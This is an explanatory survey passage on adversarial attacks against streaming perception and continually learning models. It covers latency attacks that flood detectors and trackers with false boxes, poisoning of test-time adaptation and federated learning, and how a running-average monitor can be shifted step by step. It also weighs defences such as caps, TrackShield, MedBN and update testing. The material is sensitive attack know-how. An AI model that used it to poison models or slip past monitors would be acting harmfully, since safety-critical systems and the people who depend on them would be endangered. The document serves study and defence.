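The attacker in their proof is stronger than any of those above. It knows the model completely, sits between the stream and the model, and can alter the same item differently each time the model reads it. The only restriction is that the average size of the changes over the whole stream cannot exceed ε. Size is measured as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an item's numbers.

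The defence adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input. Earlier methods of this kind run the model about a million times on different noisy copies of one input, which would take far too long on a stream. Kumar and colleagues run it once, so the defence costs almost no time. They prove that the attack can lower the model's average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most

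w · erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy inputs to the model, one centred on the original item and the other on the altered item. If the attack moves the item by a distance d, the probability of any given output can change by at most erf(d / (2√2 σ)), which is small when the distributions overlap heavily. Each item affects at most w outputs, so the bound includes a factor of w. Because erf flattens as d grows, the bound is largest when the attacker spreads the changes evenly, so it depends only on the average change and not on the length of the stream.

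If the average change is a quarter of the noise level, the bound is 20 percentage points for a window of two items and 40 for a window of four. For a window of ten, it exceeds 99 points and guarantees practically nothing. A short memory therefore gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the model with less evidence. With an average change of only a tenth of the noise level, the bound would be 8 points if the car in the running example used two frames, and 68 if it used all 17 available before it has to brake. For models that use the entire stream so far, earlier guarantees of this type weaken as the stream grows and eventually become meaningless.

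Kumar and colleagues tested the method on spoken digits and on motion sensors that record whether a person is walking, standing or lying down. The main tests used windows of two items, which is half a second of speech or ten seconds of movement. Under the attacks they tried, the protected models always did better than the guarantee. These results are consistent with the proof, but they don't show how close a better attack could come to the bound. Kumar and colleagues have not proved that the bound is as tight as possible. For a window of one item, they found it only slightly looser than the best existing guarantee in the range where either is useful.

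The guarantee covers only small changes. Each speech item has 4,000 samples on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.4, one of the noise levels tested, the 20-point bound applies to an average change of 0.1, or 0.0016 per sample if the attacker spreads it evenly. The protective noise is about 250 times larger than that per-sample change. The bound is also measured from the model's performance with this noise added, which may already be lower than without it.

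The bursts of Gong and colleagues would be too large for a useful guarantee. At a tenth of full loudness and spread evenly over one second, they would change each item by about 0.7, assuming the 0-to-1 scale is the usual audio range cut in half. Even with the strongest noise in the speech tests, σ = 0.8, the bound on a stream attacked this way throughout would be 68 points.

Both the guarantee and the limit on the attacker are averages over the stream. Kumar and colleagues note that an attacker may wait for a critical moment, such as a car approaching a stop sign, and their proof covers an attacker who saves up changes for it. But errors at that moment barely change the average. If an attack made the detector wrong in all 17 frames before the car has to brake and in no others, its average accuracy over an hour of driving would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points.

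## Inputs built to slow down a vehicle's perception

An attacker can also use false boxes to delay a camera system's output instead of making it wrong. Removing duplicate boxes after detection and matching the rest to objects already being tracked both take longer when there are more boxes. Hundreds of false boxes in a frame therefore delay the real ones, even if the car would never have braked for any of the false ones.

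### Why more boxes take more time

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces them to one. NMS discards the boxes with low confidence and sorts the rest. It then keeps the most confident box, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next remaining box. Because the software compares boxes in pairs, the work grows with the square of their number. There are 378 pairs with 28 boxes and 288 million with 24,000.

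Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, measured the effect on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and similar machines. A typical photograph produced 28 candidate boxes for NMS and took 16 ms to process in total, while a typical altered photograph produced 24,000 and took 218 ms. The time rose much less than the number of pairs of boxes because a graphics processor compares many pairs at once, and because fixed overhead accounts for most of the time when there are few boxes.

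The tracker compares each detected box with every track, so 7 boxes and 20 tracks require 140 comparisons. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene in which an alteration too faint to see raises the number of boxes from 7 to 40, which requires 800 comparisons with the same 20 tracks.

The number of tracks also grows, because a box that matches no track can start a new one, which the tracker keeps for a while after the box disappears. Suppose the 33 extra boxes appear in new places in every frame, each starts a track, and the tracker keeps each track for 30 frames. After one second there are 1,010 tracks, and matching 40 boxes against them takes 40,400 comparisons, nearly 290 times as many as before the attack. Many systems limit the number of boxes per frame, but that limit does not apply to tracks.

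In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues describe the same pattern in other systems, including language models that an attacker can induce to reason for longer.

### From slow detectors to slow trackers

In *Phantom Sponges* (2023), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues attacked non-maximum suppression with a universal perturbation that adds candidate boxes while trying to preserve the detector's results for real objects. These aims conflict. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, one version of the attack produced 9,000 candidate boxes and preserved 77% of the original detections. A stronger perturbation produced 19,000 but preserved only 18%.

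Overload raises the detector's confidence in as many boxes as possible, concentrating on the parts of the image where few boxes have appeared so far. It does not try to preserve the real detections. On the Jetson NX, it raised the average time per image from 23 to 230 ms, long enough for the car in the running example to travel 4.6 m. Larger graphics processors slowed down less, taking three to six times as long as normal. An A100, a data-center processor, went from 16 to 54 ms. When only one image in four was altered, the Jetson's average still rose to 81 ms.

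Chen and colleagues needed about three minutes to alter a batch of 16 images, which is far too slow for live video.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, turned to the tracker, because the limit on boxes per frame restricts how far an attack on the detector can slow down the later steps. SlowTrack works around the two rules described earlier, that a tracker confirms a track only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after many frames without a match:

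1. Divide the image into regions and create false boxes in one region for just long enough that the tracker confirms them.
2. Move to the next region and do the same there, while the tracker keeps the tracks from the previous region in case their objects return.
3. Go back to each region for one frame shortly before the tracker would delete its tracks.

If the tracker needs three frames to confirm a track and keeps a lost track for 30 frames, this schedule can maintain false tracks in up to 28 regions. The attack creates the boxes by raising the detector's confidence, keeping the boxes small so that NMS removes fewer of them for overlapping, and placing them where they match the lost tracks. The attack had no effect without the confidence term, and removing either of the other two terms reduced its effect by a quarter to a third.

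Ma and colleagues tested four detector-and-tracker combinations on two sets of videos and three graphics cards, making 24 set-ups. On average, SlowTrack added 28.4 times the whole pipeline's normal processing time, compared with 17.4 times for Overload and 8.6 times for Phantom Sponges.

They then used Apollo to simulate the consequences in two situations: another car changing lanes and a junction with a stop sign. The table shows the pipeline they considered most typical of real cars, which combines the detector YOLOv5 with a simple tracker. The distances are for the car in the running example.

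| Attack in Ma and colleagues' test | Time per frame | Distance at 20 m/s | Crashes in 20 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 21 ms | 0.4 m | 0% |
| Phantom Sponges | 199 ms | 4.0 m | 15% |
| Overload | 411 ms | 8.2 m | 35% |
| SlowTrack | 1,082 ms | 21.6 m | 95% |

The car in the example has 0.57 s before it must brake. Phantom Sponges and Overload would use up much of that time, but only SlowTrack would exceed it. Across all four pipelines, SlowTrack caused crashes in 95% of runs, Overload in 41% and Phantom Sponges in 20%. Ma and colleagues combine the last two figures into "around 30%" for earlier attacks. (Their introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but the detailed results support 95%.)

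Ma and colleagues added the measured delays to the simulation instead of feeding altered images to Apollo, so these crash rates show the effect of a given delay but not whether an attacker could cause it on the road. They also assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely and edits the video digitally. In a preliminary test, also digital, they confined the alteration to a visible patch, which slowed the YOLOv5 pipeline more than the faint alteration did.

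*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later moved the attack into the physical world, using footage filmed from a car's point of view as it drove, braked and turned. The attack caused an average delay of 2.5 s with about 1,900 tracks, less than in the digital tests. The tracker accounted for 99% of the delay and NMS for 1%.

Muller, Song and colleagues object that earlier attacks relied on digital changes or large, highly visible patches. Their attack, DetStorm, creates false objects with projected light. According to a summary of their paper, *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Perception* (2025), the attack increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average, to about six times the normal number, and caused delays of up to 8.1 s. A car at 20 m/s would travel 162 m during that worst-case delay.

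### Detectors that do not need NMS

Some newer detectors have no NMS step to attack. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to give only one confident box per object. RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, always produces 300 predictions and is trained to assign one to each object. All three do the same amount of computation on an empty road as on a crowded street.

TrackFlood attacks the tracker that processes the output of such detectors. It raises as many predictions as possible above the confidence threshold and spreads them across the image, because boxes that lie close together may end up in a single track. Gu and colleagues computed one universal perturbation for each detector from 17 driving sequences, then applied it unchanged to other frames. They ran everything on a Jetson AGX Orin, the vehicle computer used in the 3D detection tests.

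The detectors' running time changed by at most 1%. Changing each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, a common limit in research on faint alterations, raised RT-DETR's detections from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and made the tracker take 2.2 times as long. YOLO26's detections rose only from 6.0 to 9.1, far fewer than the 40 in the example above. The tracker took between 0.6 and 3.7 ms longer per frame, and the car in the running example travels less than 8 cm in that extra time.

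Gu and colleagues also varied the tracker and the strength of the alteration. They used a deadline of 33 ms, the interval between frames. The times in the table are for the detector and tracker combined.

| Detector and tracker in the TrackFlood test | Slowdown, 8 levels | Deadlines missed | Slowdown, 32 levels | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.5× | 0% | 6.9× | 62% |
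| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.1× | 0% | 13.5× | 100% |
| YOLOv10, BoT-SORT with motion compensation | 1.1× | 12% | 3.3× | 100% |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.2× | 0% | 3.1× | 0% |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.1× | 0% | 1.9× | 26% |

At the standard attack strength, only BoT-SORT with motion compensation missed any deadlines. This tracker first estimates how the camera has moved, which takes 12 to 21 ms regardless of the number of boxes. With YOLOv10, it missed 7% of deadlines even at half the standard strength, when the attack slowed it by only about 1%. Most of its missed deadlines were therefore due to the tracker's own slowness, not the attack.

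At four times the standard strength, some trackers missed every deadline, but YOLO26 with ByteTrack still missed none. The number of false boxes it produced had stopped growing at just under 100 per frame. Gu and colleagues treat this strength as a stress test and do not claim the alteration would go unnoticed.

The results also depend on how the designer connects the detector and the tracker. Gu and colleagues ran them one after the other. If the detector can start on the next frame while the tracker is still working, a slower tracker does not reduce throughput until it takes longer than the detector. Many of the false objects were chairs, umbrellas and other things that a driving system could discard before tracking. An attacker could concentrate on false cars and pedestrians instead, but Gu and colleagues have not tested this.

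### Doubts about the size of the effect

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, argue that attacks on NMS do little harm in practice. They built a framework called EVADE to assess how practical attacks are, and found that attacks published at leading conferences had "very limited negative effects" in realistic deployments. According to the TrackFlood paper, several attacks lost most of their effect on other hardware, in other software formats or at lower numerical precision, and the remaining delay was often short enough for the later steps to tolerate. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, add that EVADE's findings cast doubt on whether the attacks transfer between families of detectors.

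In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Overload against two generations of the same detector family in TensorRT, a format that speeds up models on Nvidia hardware. Their measurements support the sceptics for one detector and contradict them for the other.

| Computer in Wang and colleagues' test | YOLOv5s, normal | YOLOv5s, attacked | YOLOv8s, normal | YOLOv8s, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
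| Jetson Xavier NX | 31 ms | 419 ms | 42 ms | 46 ms |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19 ms | 88 ms | 18 ms | 22 ms |
| Desktop card (4070 Ti Super) | 6 ms | 29 ms | 3 ms | 4 ms |

The newer detector hardly slowed down on any of them. The older one became more than 13 times slower on the weakest computer, but the desktop card still finished within the 33 ms between frames. In tests with the less optimized PyTorch software, however, Phantom Sponges and Overload pushed the processing time past 33 ms even on a fast processor, the A100.

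In their survey, Gu and colleagues argue that whether a slowdown makes the whole system fail also depends on the model's share of the total time, the time left before the deadline, whether a limit already restricts the work, and whether the extra work accumulates or slows other programs on the same hardware. By these criteria, a test of NMS alone is weak evidence about a complete vehicle. NMS starts over with every frame, so a small delay does not grow, whereas false tracks accumulate from one frame to the next.

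Zonghua Gu and Amin Saremi co-wrote both the survey and TrackFlood, so the survey is not independent evidence that the danger has moved to the tracker. Monteuuis and Petit criticize NMS attacks but also co-wrote DetStorm, so they evidently don't dismiss latency attacks in general.

EVADE's criticism is strongest against attacks tuned to one detector on one computer. It is weaker against SlowTrack, whose delays came mainly from the tracker and were large on all three graphics cards. There is little evidence from moving vehicles for either kind of attack.

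### Training the detector and cleaning its input

One defence is to train the detector on altered images so that it produces fewer false boxes. Wang and colleagues noticed that false boxes appear more easily in the background, such as an empty stretch of road, than on real objects. Their method, Underload, therefore starts by altering only the background of the training images and gradually extends the alterations towards the objects. They also calculate how many candidate boxes the computer can handle before the deadline, based on the speed of the processor and its memory, and stop training once the altered images produce fewer than that.

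On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, above the 30 that the car in the running example needs. The trained detectors also ran as fast under Overload as they did normally in all the TensorRT tests, including the one where YOLOv5s had slowed to 419 ms.

Underload makes a detector less accurate when nobody is attacking. On a collection of everyday photographs, YOLOv5s fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. On driving footage, which has many small and distant objects, it fell by almost a third, from 50.7 to 34.6. Under the Overload attack, the detector trained with Underload scored 26.5 on that footage, much better than the ordinary detector's 4.7 but only about half of what the ordinary detector scores without an attack. A car that used Underload would miss more objects on every trip, even if it were never attacked.

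Cleaning the input requires no retraining. Gu and colleagues summarize work by Schoof and colleagues, who resized each image by a random amount in one direction before detection. This cut the time for non-maximum suppression (NMS) by up to 90% on an attacked YOLOv5 model. But it doesn't limit how much computation an attack can cause, and an attacker who expects the resizing can look for an alteration that still works afterward. The image-cleaning methods in the GateDrain tests failed against attackers who adapted to them.

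### Limiting the work

Caps limit the amount of work directly, whatever the image contains. The survey distinguishes admission caps, such as the limit on server requests in the GateDrain tests, from emission caps, which limit only the output of a slow step. An emission cap on NMS saves little time because NMS has already done most of its comparisons when the cap applies. Chen and colleagues showed this indirectly by changing how readily NMS deletes overlapping boxes. In a typical attacked image, the strictest setting left about 550 boxes and the loosest left all 24,000, yet processing took 200 and 245 ms respectively.

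A limit on one step's output can also limit the next step's input. A maximum of 500 boxes after non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces the number of boxes that reach the tracker in each frame, but it does not protect NMS, which runs before the limit applies. SlowTrack still works under such a limit because the tracker stores tracks from many frames.

In the TrackFlood paper, Gu and colleagues tested a cap that passes only the detector's most confident boxes to the tracker. With RT-DETR and the standard alteration, a cap of ten boxes reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1%, but it admitted only 42% of the detections in unaltered frames. A cap of 20 admitted 70% but left a slowdown of 6%. YOLO26 detects fewer objects, so a cap of ten admitted 95% of its detections and reduced the slowdown from 17% to 10%.

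For RT-DETR, the cap of ten does more harm than the attack. The attack caused no missed deadlines at this strength, while the cap discards more than half of the detections even without an attack. The cap might be worthwhile against the stronger alterations that do cause missed deadlines, but Gu and colleagues did not measure this. They also counted boxes without checking which were real or important, so the 42% kept could include most of the nearby pedestrians or few of them.

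### Keeping the tracker on time

TrackShield places its limits inside the tracker, where the false tracks accumulate. It uses three measures:

- **Hard caps.** ByteTrack matches boxes to tracks in three rounds per frame, and TrackShield limits the boxes and tracks in each. In the main test, the limits were 24 tracks and 20 boxes in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third, which allows at most 564 comparisons. Gu and colleagues derived these limits from ordinary video, where 99% of frames need no more.
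- **A limit on new tracks.** A monitor compares counts such as the number of tracks and the share of boxes that find a match with their recent normal values. If a frame looks abnormal, the tracker may start at most 15 new tracks.
- **Deletion.** If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, TrackShield deletes tracks that meet two of three conditions: they are new, they have few consecutive matches, or their confidence is low.

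Gu and colleagues tested these measures against SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, with no limit on how strongly the attack could alter the images. Even without an attack, the full pipeline took longer than 33 ms on this computer, so they set the deadline at 50 ms.

| Set-up in the TrackShield test | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
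| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limit on new tracks and deletion only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, hard caps only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all three measures | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

The caps removed most of the delay, but the tracker still had to store and update the tracks that the caps kept out of the matching. Deletion removed those tracks too. Results were similar on five other videos, where TrackShield made tracking under attack 23 to 27 times faster. On a seventh video, the attack barely worked.

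The full defence left an average of 1.8 tracks on a street that normally has about 20. Gu and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by comparing the tracker's output with 12,075 hand-labelled boxes around real people.

| Set-up in the TrackShield accuracy test | Real boxes missed | False boxes reported |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3,860 (32%) | 1,175 |
| No attack, TrackShield | 4,007 (33%) | 1,162 |
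| Attack, no defence | 8,263 (68%) | 189,508 |
| Attack, TrackShield | 12,047 (99.8%) | 36 |

Without an attack, TrackShield makes the tracker miss about 1% more of the real boxes and adds roughly a millisecond of tracking time. Under attack, it keeps the tracker on time, but the tracker misses almost all the real boxes. The deletion rule is only part of the reason, since the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real boxes when Gu and colleagues spared new tracks from immediate deletion. The caps also contribute, because they admit the most confident boxes first and the attack makes false boxes confident.

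TrackShield's alarm threshold must also be set carefully. At a slightly lower threshold, TrackShield treated nearly every ordinary frame as abnormal and deleted the new tracks. It then missed 82% of the real boxes, even without an attack. Gu and colleagues found that a milder deletion rule prevented this failure.

They argue that even poor output, if prompt, gives the car's monitoring and fallback systems a chance to respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves the later steps working from outdated information about the road. This holds only if the car can detect that the output has become unreliable, and an empty list of pedestrians looks the same whether the road is clear or the tracker has discarded everyone on it.

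TrackShield's monitor could provide the warning, since it reacted to 95% of attacked frames and 5% of ordinary ones. At 30 frames a second, that 5% means more than one false alarm a second, so the car would have to wait for a longer run of alarms before slowing down. An attacker could trigger the fallback on purpose, and doing so to many cars at once could overload remote staff, as the San Francisco blackout did.

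Limits inside the tracker also come too late to shorten any slow step before them. Gu and colleagues applied the SlowTrack images to a version of BoT-SORT that computes a description of each object's appearance before matching. TrackShield reduced this tracker's time per frame from 26.7 to 10.9 s, and nearly all of the remaining time was spent describing boxes that the caps would later reject. A cap between the detector and the tracker, as in the TrackFlood paper, would limit that work too, and Gu and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of limit.

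Neither team tested its defence against an attacker who adapts to it. Wang and colleagues used three existing attacks, and Gu and colleagues used SlowTrack and their own TrackFlood without adapting either to the caps. The limit of 564 comparisons still holds against any attacker, because TrackShield enforces it before the matching begins. The limit does not cover the detector or the tracker's other work, such as predicting where each track will move.

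An attacker who knows about the caps could also use them to hide real objects instead of causing a delay. If the tracker accepts only the ten boxes with the highest confidence scores, ten false boxes that score higher than the real ones are enough to hide every pedestrian in the frame.

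## Poisoned data sent to models that keep learning after deployment

TrackShield's monitor compares each frame with recent normal values, so an attacker who supplies some of those values may be able to gradually change what counts as normal. The simplest monitor of this kind keeps a running average. Suppose it moves the average 5% of the way to each new point and rejects points more than 1 unit away. If an attacker sends every point and always places it 1 unit above the current average, each point moves the average by 0.05. After 100 points, the average has moved 5 units without a single rejection, and the monitor would now reject an honest point at the original average.

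If only one point in ten comes from the attacker and the honest points all lie at zero, the honest points pull the average back. When the average is at c, an attacker's point moves it up by 0.05 and an honest point moves it down by 0.05c. These effects balance when 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.9 × 0.05c, which gives c = 0.11. With a smaller step, the average settles at the same value but takes longer to reach it. It gets halfway in about 15 updates with 5% steps and about 150 with 0.5% steps.

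An attacker who sends a share p of the points can hold the average at p/(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a third of the points and 1 for half. With more than half, the average passes 1, the monitor starts to reject the honest points, and the average can then move without limit.

The average can move this far because the monitor measures distance from a value that the attacker has already shifted. If it measured from zero, even an attacker who sent every point could not push the average beyond 1. But the monitor would also reject legitimate data whenever the true value moved by more than 1, and the running average is used precisely to follow such changes.

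*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses this attack for detectors that accept any point within a fixed radius of a moving center. The attacker's best single step is to add a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the point they eventually want accepted. The analysis assumes the attacker knows the method and all the data, and can add points but not change existing ones. Someone who can read the traffic to a server and send their own messages is in this position.

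### Why deployed models keep learning

A fixed model gets worse as the data it receives becomes less like its training data. Weather and light change what a camera records, users' tastes change, and new devices change the traffic on a network. Developers therefore let some deployed models keep learning. In online learning, the model updates on new examples that come with labels or user feedback, as many recommendation systems do. In test-time adaptation, it updates on the unlabelled inputs it receives, guided by its own predictions or the inputs' average properties. In federated learning, many devices (clients) each compute an update from their own data, and a server combines the updates into a shared model.

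Test-time adaptation can greatly reduce errors. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of tiny photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar faults. A fixed model misclassified 43.8% of them, while seven adaptation methods misclassified between 16.4% and 21.0%.

An attacker who alters an input to a fixed model changes only the answer to that input, but if the model learns from the input, the alteration can also change the answers to other people's unaltered inputs. Such poisoning can outlast the attack. A tracker deletes a false track within a few seconds, but a changed parameter stays changed until further learning corrects it or somebody restores an older version of the model.

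Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against data poisoning. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

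### Harmless-looking updates followed by a collapse

An ordinary poisoning attack is meant to do damage with every batch of data, so accuracy falls gradually and the operator has time to stop the updates. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that does nearly all its damage in the last step. In a preparatory phase, the attacker's data hardly affect accuracy but make the model extremely sensitive to a later "trigger batch", so that a single update on that batch ruins the model.

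The method relies on gradients. A gradient gives the direction of parameter change that raises the model's loss (its measure of error) fastest, and a learning step moves the parameters against the gradient of the current batch. If β is the step size, g the gradient on the trigger batch and v the gradient on separate test data, the step changes the loss on the test data by about −β(v · g). Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the product is positive and learning from one batch also improves the answers on other data. The preparatory phase moves the model to a state where the product is strongly negative, so the same learning step makes the other answers worse. The trigger batch can therefore consist entirely of unaltered data. To keep accuracy up during the preparatory phase, each update combines an ordinary learning step with a small push towards the state where the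 product is strongly negative.

Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 for 20,000 updates, reaching 83.4% accuracy. The preparatory phase took another 1,000 updates and lowered accuracy to 82.1%. One update on a clean trigger batch then lowered it to 27.7%. Even if the attacker poisoned all the data in the preparatory phase, that would be less than 5% of the data the model had learned from.

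These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker changes the clients' updates directly. A common defence is gradient clipping, which shortens any update that exceeds a set length. The table compares the attack with an ordinary one, in which the attacker tries to do all the damage in a single update.

| Clipping limit | Accuracy after the ordinary attack | Accuracy after preparation and a clean trigger batch |
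|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Clipping stops the ordinary attack because that attack needs one very large update. An attack on the prepared model needs only a modest update, so a limit of 10 hardly helps. The strictest limit prevented nearly all the damage in both cases, but clipping also slows learning from legitimate data, and a model that learns too slowly cannot keep up with changes in that data.

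The attack was much weaker when Pang and colleagues simulated online learning, where the attacker can only alter images. With changes of up to 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, a poisoned trigger batch sent after preparation lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.1% in one update. Without preparation, a poisoned trigger batch lowered it from 83.4% to 80.9%. Some larger drops in the same tests depended on raising the training program's momentum setting from 0.9 to 1.1, which an attacker who only sends images could not normally do. In a separate comparison, the final update lowered accuracy by 12.0 points when the attacker had poisoned every image in the preparatory phase and by 6.2 points when they had poisoned one in ten.

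The attacker also tracks the model's parameters throughout and knows the trigger batch in advance. A participant in federated learning receives the shared model and can send back any update, so the threat is more realistic there than for a service that learns from its users' photographs.

Pang and colleagues also scored the altered images with four anomaly detectors. Images from the preparatory phase scored as more normal than ordinary poisoned images altered by the same amount. This comparison doesn't show how many of the preparatory images a detector would have caught at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

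### How a few inputs can change the answers for a whole batch

Test-time adaptation uses no labels, so an attacker only has to submit inputs. The weak point is often batch normalization, a step in many image networks that subtracts an average from the network's internal values and divides the result by their spread. A fixed model uses an average and spread computed from its training data. The simplest form of test-time adaptation computes them from the current batch instead, which lets the network correct for changes that affect every image, such as poor light. But each image's result then depends on the other images in the batch.

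Suppose five images produce the internal values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3. If an attacker replaces the last image with one that produces 100, the average rises to 22. The third image's value used to equal the average and is now far below it, although nobody has altered that image.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned this into an attack. The attacker picks another user's image and a wrong label for it, then repeatedly adjusts a few of their own images, recalculating the batch's averages and the model's answer each time. On ImageNet-C, a collection of larger corrupted photographs, the model gave the chosen wrong label over 92% of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious (ten images in a batch of 200). Other versions of the attack raise the error rate for everyone in the batch, or change one answer while keeping the rest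 correct to avoid detection.

Most of these attacks distorted the batch's averages and did not exploit the parameter updates. This damage ends with the batch, because the next batch has its own averages. Methods such as TENT also adjust some of the network's parameters after each batch to make its predictions more confident, and those changes carry over to later batches.

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker, for example a malicious insider, knows the model's current parameters and can read the other users' inputs. Adapting to each image separately would prevent one user from affecting another, but Wu and colleagues note that this usually performs worse.

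### Attackers who cannot see the model or other users' data

Su and colleagues argue that these assumptions exaggerate the danger. A cloud service doesn't show its users each other's inputs, and its parameters change all the time. An attacker also cannot try hundreds of versions of an image on the live model, because the model learns from every attempt. In their setup, the attacker therefore knows only the original model and the answers to its own inputs, and can send only part of the stream.

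The attacker uses those answers to train a model that imitates the live one, then uses it to prepare the poisoned images. These images must also produce internal values similar to those of ordinary images, so that the damage carries over to the ordinary ones. One version of the attack (high entropy) makes the live model spread its probability evenly over all the wrong labels, and another (low entropy) makes it confident in a single wrong label. The table gives the error rates on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C, where the fixed model's error was 43.8%.

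| Adaptation method | No attack | 2023 attack under the new limits | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

Under these limits, the 2023 attack did little harm except to TENT. The new attacks made TENT worse than a model that never adapts. EATA skips inputs the model is uncertain about, which protects it better from the high-entropy attack than from the low-entropy one. CoTTA and ROID keep an average of the model over many updates, and no attack in the table raised their error by more than 2.7 points. When Su and colleagues concentrated the poison in a short period instead of spreading it out, the highest error was 20.9% for CoTTA and 20.1% for ROID.

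On ImageNet-C, a model adapting with TENT had a lower error rate than the fixed model even under attack. The worst attack raised its error from 63.5% to 78.0%, while the fixed model's error was 82.1%. Adaptation can also do harm without an attacker. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT's error without an attack was 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the fixed model.

CoTTA was much less robust in a federated test. In *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), ten clients adapt to their own images from CIFAR-100-C and share their updates. Five are malicious and alter half of their images, so a quarter of all images are poisoned. The honest clients' accuracy fell from 65.9% to 50.7% with CoTTA and from 68.1% to 55.2% with TENT. Iftee and colleagues attribute CoTTA's larger loss to the larger number of parameters it updates. For the same clients, the fixed model reached 53.2%, which is higher than CoTTA's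 accuracy under attack.

Sharing updates brought no benefit here to offset this risk. With TENT and no attack, clients that adapted alone scored 68.6%, slightly more than the 68.1% they scored when they shared updates. In the test with malicious clients, honest clients that adapted alone scored 67.2%, 12 points more than those that shared.

### Medians, slow updates and trusted data

Filters that discard suspicious inputs can miss poisoned ones, which don't always look suspicious. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, put 40 malicious images into each batch of 200 and applied the filters of two adaptation methods, which discard inputs the model is unsure about. At least 15% of the remaining images were malicious, compared with 20% before filtering. The model tended to be confident about the malicious images, so the filters kept most of them.

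Park and colleagues instead replace the average in batch normalization with the median, the middle value in order of size. In the example with five values, changing 5 to 100 raises the average from 3 to 22 but leaves the median at 3. They prove that a single malicious value can move the average any distance, whereas the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as these are in the majority. When a fifth of the values are malicious and extremely high, the median rises from the middle of the honest values to a point above 62.5% of them.

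This guarantee covers only the center, because MedBN still computes the spread as an average of squared distances, which a single extreme value can inflate. In the example, the spread around the median rises from 1.4 to 43, and dividing by it leaves the four clean values almost equal. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread. This gave strong protection but substantially lowered accuracy, so they kept the average. Real images limit how extreme an internal value can become, and in the paper's tests MedBN protected better than the existing defenses with all seven adaptation methods.

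Su and colleagues tested combinations of other defences on TENT's basic method, again on CIFAR-10-C.

| Defences | Error, low-entropy attack | Error, high-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip uncertain inputs | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| The same, and require similar answers for altered copies of an input | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| The same, and learn from a slow-moving average of the model | 20.2% | 19.8% |

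The slow-moving average moves 0.1% of the way toward the current model at each update, so a sudden change takes about 700 updates to reach half its full effect. This delays the response to poison, but it delays the response to real changes in the world just as much. Su and colleagues also tried undoing part of the learning by resetting each parameter to its original value with a probability of 1% at every update, which would erase half of the changes within 69 updates. The resets helped on their own, with errors of 29.7% and 50.7%, but did not improve the full combination.

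Restoring an older version of the model should also help against accumulative poisoning, because the attack takes time to prepare. In one of Pang and colleagues' tests, accuracy after a clean trigger batch was 77.7% with 100 preparatory updates and 41.7% with 500. A system that restored a trusted copy every 100 updates would lose much less accuracy to the attack, but it would also lose everything useful it had learned since the last restoration.

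The operator can also test each updated model on trusted, labelled data that users cannot influence, and deploy it only if it passes. This would easily catch the fall in accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% in Pang and colleagues' scenario, which the monitor detects only after the update. The operator would then have to go back to a version from before the preparation, because the version immediately before the failed update may be just as sensitive to the next batch. The preparation lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, which an operator could mistake for ordinary variation. Testing also delays every update, and the trusted data must be kept current, or the operator will reject updates that correctly reflect changes in the world.

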